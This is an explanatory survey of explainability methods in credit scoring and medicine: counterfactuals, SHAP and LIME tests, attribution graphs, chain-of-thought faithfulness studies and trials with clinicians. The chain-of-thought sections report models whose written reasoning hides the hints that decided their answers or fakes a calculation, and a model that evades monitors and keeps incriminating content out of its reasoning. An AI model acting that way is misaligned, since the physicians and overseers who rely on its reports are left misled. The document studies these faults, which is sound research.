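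By this measure, a higher income is the closest counterfactual. If incomes varied less and their MAD was 0.5, the extra $10,000 would be a distance of 2, and the missed payment would be the closest instead. A counterfactual therefore depends on the choice of distance, much as an attribution depends on the choice of reference.

A single distance measure can also give several answers. With a neural network, a search can end at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues started each search from several random points and kept the best result, but they note that the other results can serve as explanations too. Several answers may be more helpful than the closest one alone, because an applicant may be able to act on only some of them.

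Being told "no missed payment" helps the woman if she paid on time and the record is wrong, but she can't act on it if she really missed the payment. She might be able to raise her income within a year, but the method treats features as independent, and moving to a better-paid job would also reset her time with her employer, which many lenders consider. The lender may also have changed its model by the time she applies again.

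In the law school example, the counterfactuals also gave direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. For two Black students with below-average predictions, the smallest change that produced an average prediction was to raise their entrance exam score and change their race to white. For the three white students, the same network's counterfactuals changed only the exam score, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the model ignores race.

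### Testing explanation tools on credit data

Blattner and Spiess tested whether commercial and open-source tools can identify the features behind a refusal. They used credit bureau records of about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. Their models predicted whether a person would seriously fall behind on a card, go bankrupt or have a card debt written off within two years. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features, while two complex ones, boosted trees and a larger neural network, used 652. The AUC was 0.82 for the logistic regression and 0.87 for the boosted trees.

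The researchers drew 3,000 people for whom the boosted trees predicted a default risk above 10%, and treated them as if they had been refused loans. Five companies supplied four reasons for each person and model, and the researchers added four open-source tools. All nine tools were based on either SHAP or LIME.

The first test looks for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four features. If the model would accept that applicant, something other than the four features must have mattered. The second test changes the four features' values in a favourable direction and checks whether the predicted risk falls below 10%. The table gives averages for three ways of choosing the four features.

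| | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Approved after changes, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Approved after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A good tool has a low share of accepted neighbours and a high share of approvals after changes. For complex models, the SHAP tools in the first row did well and LIME was hardly better than chance. LIME did much better on the logistic regression, perhaps because it assumes the model is roughly linear near each applicant.

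Two other SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their scores and ignored the sign. They did less well on complex models, and for one of them the models would have accepted 24% of the neighbours. Such a tool can list a point in the applicant's favour, such as the +2 for income in the loan example, as a reason for refusal.

The two tests catch different errors. A feature that the model ignores could pass the neighbour test if it is closely related to one that the model uses, but it would fail the second test because changing it would not change the prediction. The SHAP tools in the first row passed both tests. For the complex models, changing the features they chose always lowered the predicted risk more than changing closely correlated features did. But on those models, these tools had on average fewer than two of their four reasons in common, partly because they chose different features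 from the same group.

Most applicants stayed above 10% after the changes. Some had started far above it, and four features have limited influence in a model with 652.

Companies also had to find each person a realistic way to get approved within a year. They knew which features a person could change and how much each feature had typically changed in the past.

| Model | Changes proposed per person | Approved after the changes | Changes larger than any seen in the data |
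|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

These figures are averages over four or five tools. One tool found a route to approval for 98% of applicants refused by the boosted trees, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person. For both complex models, the four reasons for refusal and the route to approval typically shared one feature, and for over a third of applicants they shared none. A lender that wants to advise applicants on getting approved therefore needs to work out that advice separately from the reasons for refusal.

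The study didn't test how lenders translate features into the standard phrases used in the letter, such as "Length of employment", because the credit bureau had required the researchers to hide many feature names. This translation may lose a lot of information when the model has hundreds of features. A lender may also refuse people under a fixed rule, for example because they have been bankrupt. An attribution for the model's score would then give the wrong reason for the refusal, even if it was faithful to the model.

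### The duty to give reasons in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, US lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. Blattner and Spiess explain that the rules discourage giving more than four reasons and do not prescribe a method for finding them. A lender does not have to reveal its decision rules or state whether a value was too high or too low. The lender could mention the woman's income and missed payment in its letter without telling her that she was 2 points short.

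In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders using complex algorithms that they still had to give specific reasons and had to validate the accuracy of any method they used to approximate a model's behaviour. The CFPB withdrew the circular and 66 other guidance documents on May 12, 2025, in a notice titled *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

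Withdrawing guidance does not change the statutes or Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders must therefore still give reasons for refusing a loan, but they have less official guidance on how to check those reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

The CFPB has since amended the regulation itself, but the changes do not concern the reasons in a refusal letter. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21, 2026, and covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. According to the law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removes from the regulation the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately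 harms a protected group.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

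The court ruled in February 2025 that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), such a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court said the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggested it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information contains a trade secret must give it to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

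Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The ruling supersedes that interpretation for automated decisions of this kind. It can also apply when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company making the decision "draws strongly" on it.

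Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people who are significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system the right to ask the organisation that used it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act lists systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it may add little to the GDPR when a refusal is fully automated. It could matter more when a loan officer makes the decision with a model's help.

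The start date of this right is less clear. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postpones obligations for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply to systems such as credit scoring from December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which would mean it has applied since the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, so a lender could argue that no credit model falls under Article 86 until December 2027.

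### True reasons and sound decisions

The refusal letter may correctly list the missed payment and the income as factors the model used, but the refusal is still wrong if the bank confused the woman with another customer of the same name. A list of reasons is best at exposing this kind of error, because she knows her own payment history better than the lender does.

She is much less able to judge the formula. As with the two hospitals' creatinine lists, a lender that guessed the 5-point penalty would give her the same true reasons as one that estimated it from years of repayment records, and she can't see the records.

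Even the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Blattner and Spiess's training data lacked the outcome for 45% of applicants, mainly because they had been refused a card. None of the companies that built their own models tried to estimate the missing outcomes. A model's AUC on people who received credit is weak evidence of how well it would perform on people who did not.

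The reasons given for a single refusal are also poor evidence of whether a model treats groups fairly. A letter may accurately cite income even if the model's use of income disadvantages a minority more than income's link with repayment justifies. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is generally a better way to find systematic bias than explaining single decisions.

Acting on attributions may not correct such a bias either. When Blattner and Spiess removed the few features that tools had identified as the main sources of disparities between groups, fairness did not improve significantly and predictions became much less accurate. Automated searches for models that were both fair and accurate gave better results. Explanations can also be made to mislead auditors, so auditors also need access to the model and its data.

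A lender could test whether its refusals are sound by approving a small random sample of the applicants who fall just short of the pass mark and recording how many repay. If far more of them repay than the model predicted, the model underestimates how likely such applicants are to repay, even if the lender's refusal letters correctly explain the model's scores.

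## Checking a language model's diagnosis through its written reasoning and internal computation

A credit model has a fixed list of inputs, so a tool can score each one and pick four for the refusal letter. A physician who asks a language model about a patient types free text or pastes in a whole medical record. Attribution methods can score every word, but the result is hard to use. A 10,000-word record and a 300-word answer produce 3 million scores, because each word of the answer has a score for every word of the record. Many of these scores also mean little on their own. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" reverses the finding, and if the record mentions high blood pressure in twelve places, deleting one mention may change nothing.

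Unlike a credit model, a language model can write out reasons for its answer. Many models do this before answering, in text called a chain of thought. A language model produces each word from all the text so far, so the steps it writes can influence its answer. But something the text never mentions may have determined the answer instead.

The other option is to examine the model's internal computation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) uses the term mechanistic interpretability for explaining a model by its inner workings instead of its outputs.

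### A pregnant patient with high blood pressure

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, they described to the model a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to complete a sentence about the one other symptom worth asking about, and it answered "visual disturbances".

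These signs suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that raises blood pressure and can affect the liver and eyesight. The description never used the word "preeclampsia", but the researchers found active units inside the model that normally respond to that word or to discussions of the condition. They call these units features, though "internal features" is clearer because the units are part of the model's computation, not inputs like a blood pressure value.

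The model's internal features for pregnancy contributed most to those for preeclampsia, followed by the features for blood pressure and then those for the other signs. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms of the condition, including visual disturbances and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active at the same time.

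The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features and ran the model on the same text. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This experiment directly tests whether the output depends on the preeclampsia features. Scoring the words in the description could not have revealed that dependence, because the description never mentions preeclampsia.

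After its answer, the model wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, which agrees with its internal computation. The match was less clear for a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and wrote that the reply would significantly change the diagnostic approach. Internal features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) supported this suggestion, but they received only weak input from the man's symptoms. Asking about chest pain is a good way to distinguish that condition from heart failure, but Lindsey and colleagues could not establish whether the model had compared the two. A physician who read only the written reasons would probably assume that the model had made this comparison.

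Lindsey and colleagues stress that these were simple, textbook cases, and that this evidence does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. Tracing one case also cannot show that the model's reasoning is sound. A model whose leading diagnosis was preeclampsia for every pregnant woman with abdominal pain would show the same strong link from pregnancy to preeclampsia. To rule this out, the researchers would have to trace the model's computation for other patients, such as a pregnant woman with the same pain but normal blood pressure.

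### How to build an attribution graph

The researchers traced these cases with attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes in detail. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes the information at each token. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things.

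The researchers therefore train a replacement for the MLPs, made of internal features that are easier to interpret. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active internal features),

where y is the output of a layer's MLP, ŷ is the replacement's version of it, and λ sets how strongly training favours using few internal features at once. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features. Typically, only about a hundred are active at any one token. To label an internal feature, the researchers read the texts that activate it most.

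The replacement is imperfect. One built for a smaller test model gave the same most likely next token as that model for only 50% of prompts, although the researchers had left out the easiest ones. To explain a single output, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the replacement gets wrong. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the replacement reaches the answer in the same way.

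With attention fixed, the internal features affect each other linearly. The effect of one on another is an edge in the graph, and its size is

contribution = activation of the source × weight of the connection.

The contributions add up to the total input of the receiving internal feature, which becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. The arithmetic is the same as in the surgical risk model, with zero as the reference value. The table uses invented numbers for the input to a preeclampsia feature.

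| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Blood pressure | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Liver enzymes | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Headache | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

If the threshold is 1, the preeclampsia feature is active at 4.0 and would still be active at 2.0 without pregnancy. Nobody can interpret the 0.3 from the error node.

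A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so software removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer. With the usual settings, about a tenth of the nodes remain, and the graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. That often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group related internal features by hand, as they did for preeclampsia.

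The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of internal features in the original model and check whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing that feature. The predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

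These tests are less strict than they might seem. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. In another example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed internal features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. The model may never enter that state when it reads real text, so its response could be as misleading as a classifier's response to a blacked-out photograph.

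### When the graph explains little

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes. One reason for the low rate is that the graph takes the model's attention patterns as given. For example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to an internal feature for text that follows a "B", but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step took place in attention. Exam questions about diagnosis are often multiple choice, so their graphs may have the same gap.

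Graphs also normally leave out inactive internal features. If a model overlooked a blood clot in the lungs because something suppressed the relevant features, the graph would not show this unless the researchers suspected it and added those features. Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all of the computation. In the graph for a request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes.

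Lindsey and colleagues say that even when the method works, it usually takes one to two hours to get the overall picture, and longer to test it. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced free software for building graphs of popular open-weight models, which anyone can download. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot build a graph because it has no access to the model's internal values.

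Coarser methods map where a model stores knowledge. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) located knowledge about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs in five models, partly by removing whole layers. Such a map could help a developer decide where in a model to look, but it does not explain the model's answer for a particular patient.

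### Do the written reasons name the cause?

Attribution graphs can sometimes show that a model's written reasoning is false. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model could not compute this cosine. It wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the value, but the graph showed that it had divided the suggested answer, 4, by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps led to that one instead. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model reached the correct answer whatever they suggested.

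Changing the suggestion requires no access to the model's internals, so researchers can do it with any model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention the cues.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions with six types of hint to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length and detail are not evidence that an explanation is complete. In a separate experiment, training made a model use hints more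 often, but its reasoning still mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. The table covers the five types of hint that consist of added text. In one method, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method first searched for telltale phrases and passed only unclear cases to a panel of language models.

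| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data label this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

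The two measurements differ most for the professor hint. Written reasoning can mention the professor but present the choice as the result of independent analysis. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the hint may not. This makes published rates hard to compare. Young's single judge gave DeepSeek-R1 a rate of 74.8%, nearly twice the figure in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and changes to the model could all have contributed to the difference.

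The single judge's rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained almost none of the difference. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Part of the gap may arise because final answers are shorter, but a physician who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

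### Medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models now have successors. The hint was explicit, for instance that the correct answer was option B.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 92% | 86% | 89% |
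| Chose the wrong answer that the hint named | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the wrong hint | almost never | 51% | almost never |

A model might reasonably treat such a hint as reliable information. If the hint is wrong, the explanation can then present the wrong answer as a medical conclusion. A physician who writes that she suspects gallstones may get the same diagnosis back, with reasons that look independent of her suspicion. She can guard against this by leaving her suspicion out or by asking again with a different one.

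The order of the answer options had little effect in the same study. The researchers gave the models three examples in which the correct answer was always B, but the models wrongly chose B on only 1% to 2% of later questions. Not every irrelevant cue influences a model, and testing one cue gives little evidence about others.

### Newer models and less informative reasoning

Newer models do not necessarily write more informative reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can better control what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model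 besides reading its reasoning. According to Gizmodo, Astra's system card, a longer safety document, describes the decrease in monitorability as substantial.

These results concern monitoring for misbehaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about the reasons Astra would give for a diagnosis. The trend may continue, though. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly, alarmed several AI safety experts. They mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

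### Changing one fact

A physician or developer can test a model's reasoning by changing a factor in the prompt that was described as decisive in the written reasoning, then checking whether the new answer is the one that the reasoning implied. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes this principle.

The physician could change the pregnant patient's recorded blood pressure from 162/98 to 118/76, but would also have to change any other mention of high blood pressure, or the record would contradict itself. The table lists the possible results if the original reasons cited the patient's blood pressure.

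| Answer | New written reasons | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Cite the normal blood pressure | The model used blood pressure, as it had written |
| Changes | Do not mention blood pressure | Blood pressure mattered, but the new reasons leave it out |
| Stays the same | Still cite high blood pressure | The reasons do not match the record |
| Stays the same | Cite other signs instead | The other signs were enough, or the model fits its reasons to a fixed answer |

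The last row is ambiguous, and the physician may need to make further changes to settle it. A language model can also give different answers to the same text, so the physician should run both versions several times. If the model suggests preeclampsia in nine of ten runs with the real reading and eight of ten with the normal one, the difference could easily be chance, but a fall from nine to one is unlikely to be.

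Developers can automate the test over many cases. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a form of forward simulation in which a program called a simulator reads the model's reasoning and predicts the model's answer to a changed question, which may add or remove evidence or a hint. A simulator with medical knowledge could often predict the answer without the reasoning, so a developer should also measure its accuracy when the reasoning is withheld.

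### Removing a cited fact

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the facts a model cited were necessary for its answer. They asked the model for an answer with step-by-step reasons, then blacked out the part of the question that each step relied on, one step at a time, and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the reasons were often unfaithful.

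That conclusion is too strong for cases with several clues, because one clue can substitute for another, as urea can for creatinine. A model that used all of the pregnant woman's signs might well give the same answer if one were removed. Removing several cited facts together would be a better test.

Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals tended to correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But the margin of error for this difference excluded zero only for ChatGPT-5, which had just eight wrong answers to correct. Because the models started with far more right answers than wrong ones, their overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points.

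One can also test the written steps instead of the facts in the question. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measures how often an answer depends on each step. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary on tasks such as judging the tone of film reviews and solving arithmetic problems. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which was specially trained to reason, between 74% and 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on medical exam questions, perhaps because the model could recall many of the answers. A model whose reasoning is faithful in mathematics may therefore not reason faithfully about patients.

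### Checking the evidence

When a model cites a trial or guideline, the physician can look it up. She needs to confirm that the source exists, supports the claim and applies to her patient. This check can expose an invented or misquoted source, but it cannot show that the source influenced the answer, because the model might have given the same diagnosis without it.

A physician who supplies the evidence herself is also responsible for its quality. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in clinical trial reports with unknown words, toxic substances and other substitutes, then gave the reports to models. The models overwhelmingly accepted the evidence and answered confidently, without warnings. Their reasons could match the documents perfectly and still lead to a dangerous recommendation.

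*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied cases in which models departed from a source they were supposed to follow. GPT-4o mostly did this without saying so, and its reasoning discussed the document's structure instead. A Claude Sonnet model argued in 65.1% of its reasoning texts that the source was misinformation, and then departed from it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* points out that such reasoning looks responsible, and that someone who has not seen the original instruction cannot tell that the model did a different task. A reviewer therefore needs the instruction and the source as well as the reasoning.

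### How much weight to give the reasoning

Researchers who accept that written reasoning is incomplete still disagree about how useful it is. Young reports that Baker and colleagues argue it can be highly informative for monitoring without matching the computation exactly, because it only needs to correlate with the behaviour people want to detect. A medical study cited by Lindsey and colleagues offers some support for this, finding that wrong diagnoses were more likely to come with noticeable errors in the reasoning, which a physician could catch.

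A physician can also use the written reasoning without assuming it shows how the model reached its diagnosis. If the model writes that the patient takes no blood thinners but the record lists one, she has found an error, whether or not it affected the diagnosis. If the argument is sound and she can verify every step, she can act on it.

A doctor who relies on a model's written reasoning may miss something she needs to know, because the reasoning can omit it. A chain of thought may list five correct findings but leave out the hint that decided the answer, or a sixth finding that points to another disease. Checking the five findings will not reveal the omission. Lindsey and colleagues therefore say that relying on written reasoning in medicine may not be acceptable, and Afolabi and colleagues want developers to test faithfulness as well as accuracy before clinical use.

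Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. As with heatmaps, reasoning that looks wrong is more informative than reasoning that looks right. Whether plausible reasoning is enough depends on the action. Testing the pregnant woman's urine for protein is cheap and safe, so a plausible written reason is enough to justify it. Delivering her baby ten weeks early is risky, so the obstetrician would need to see the test results and examine the woman before deciding.

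## Doctors and lay people shown explanations for wrong predictions

An obstetrician can check the explanation for a model's prediction against test results, but she may not bother if the explanation sounds right. Experiments can reveal this only if some of the predictions are wrong, because if the model were always right, a participant who accepted every prediction without looking at the patient would get a perfect score. Following a model's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Several trials have measured how explanations affect over-reliance in clinicians and in people with no medical training.

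### Chest X-ray models that judged by age

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial in the medical journal JAMA that tested whether clinicians notice a bad model when they see an explanation. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that if doctors have often missed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn that being female lowers the risk.

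The trial involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that each of three conditions was a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. MDedge, a medical news site, explains that accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments. Someone who flipped a coin for each judgement would score about 50%.

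Two of the nine cases came without any AI output, and the clinicians' accuracy on these, 73.0%, served as the baseline. Six others came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The study randomly assigned clinicians to see either the predictions alone (231 people) or the predictions with heatmaps (226 people). The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

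| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained a network to predict age from X-rays and presented its output to the clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. In the university's example, the heatmap highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. The standard model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia highlights relevant parts of the lungs.

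The conditions were unusually good for spotting the model's error with a heatmap. The heatmap reflected what the model used, and it looked different for a sound and an unsound model. It also highlighted an area that was plainly wrong, unlike a heatmap for a COVID-19 classifier that responds to contrast. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in the patient whose bones were highlighted, although that patient did not have it.

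With biased models, clinicians were 2.3 points more accurate when they saw heatmaps, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error ran from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the heatmaps may have helped a little. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were with no AI.

Jabbour thinks the difficulty is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. For instance, someone used to coarse heatmaps might see a collarbone highlighted and assume the heatmap was imprecise, when the highlight was the best clue that the model was judging something other than the lungs. Later experiments tested whether explanations in words would avoid that problem.

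### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting a skin diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026. The exact figures below come from the preprint and match the rounded ones the lead author gave in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI.

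In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged every photograph twice, with and without the AI. The researchers selected the photographs so that the AI was right about exactly ten of the 12 and wrong about two. Each person saw one of four formats:

- the prediction and the model's confidence, with no explanation
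- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis as the prediction
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images.

GPT-4V wrote the explanations to support whatever diagnosis a separate classifier network had given, so they did not describe the classifier's computation. If the classifier had relied on a ruler at the edge of the photograph, GPT-4V would still have written the same sort of text about borders and colours. The similar photographs were also one-sided, because a person who received a wrong prediction of melanoma saw only melanomas to compare with the mole.

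The table shows how the AI changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanation formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. One would expect this if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge when to follow it.

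The last column depends on how accurate the AI is. For the written explanation, ten right predictions and two wrong ones give (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7 points. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, the written explanation would have lowered accuracy by almost 4 points and the prediction alone by 3. Similarly, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's senior researchers, says in Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong prediction does more harm than a right one does good, and that people improved because the model was very good.

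Lay people's average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI, but they would have reached 83.3% by accepting every prediction. Most of the gain came from harmless moles, for which accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since half of the photographs showed harmless moles, accuracy for melanomas, which are more dangerous to miss, must have risen by only about 1 point.

The overall differences between the formats were not statistically significant. Wrong predictions did more harm with a written explanation than alone, but this difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.035).

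Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, but agreed only moderately. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained about 12 points more from written explanations than from heatmaps, and 9 points more than from similar photographs. They seem to have found the text convincing even when the dermatologists did not. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

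The signs described in the text were seldom missing from the photograph. More often, they were only partly present or hard to see. For one harmless but irregular mole that the classifier had labelled melanoma, the text described how the two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and someone without training cannot tell how much is too much.

### Primary care physicians on a harder task

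The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a different task, so their results are not directly comparable with those of lay people. The physicians had to name up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone, and the cases covered 34 conditions. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and this rose by about 21 percentage points with AI.

Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy in any of the four formats. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI erred.

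The figures support a weaker conclusion, because the physicians' accuracy was already low. If a physician who would have named the wrong disease anyway adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis instead, accuracy doesn't change. Counting how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been more informative.

The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. It classes people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Suppose a physician ignores the AI completely and has an 11.5% chance of being right about any case. With two wrong predictions, the chance of missing both is 0.885 × 0.885, or 78%, so this independent physician would usually count as deferential. For a lay person who is right 69.7% of the time, the chance is only 9%. (Both calculations assume that the cases the AI got wrong were no harder than the others.)

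The finding that deferential people performed worse on their own relies on the same measure. Without AI, deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time and the others 72.5%. Less skilled people may well defer more, but they are also more likely to get two particular photographs wrong even without AI, so part of this difference follows from how deference was defined.

To separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and the share classed as deferential was about 7 percentage points higher. This is the study's best evidence that clinical experience protects people from wrong advice, but it is not conclusive, because students who know less dermatology would more often be classed as deferential even if they ignored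 the AI.

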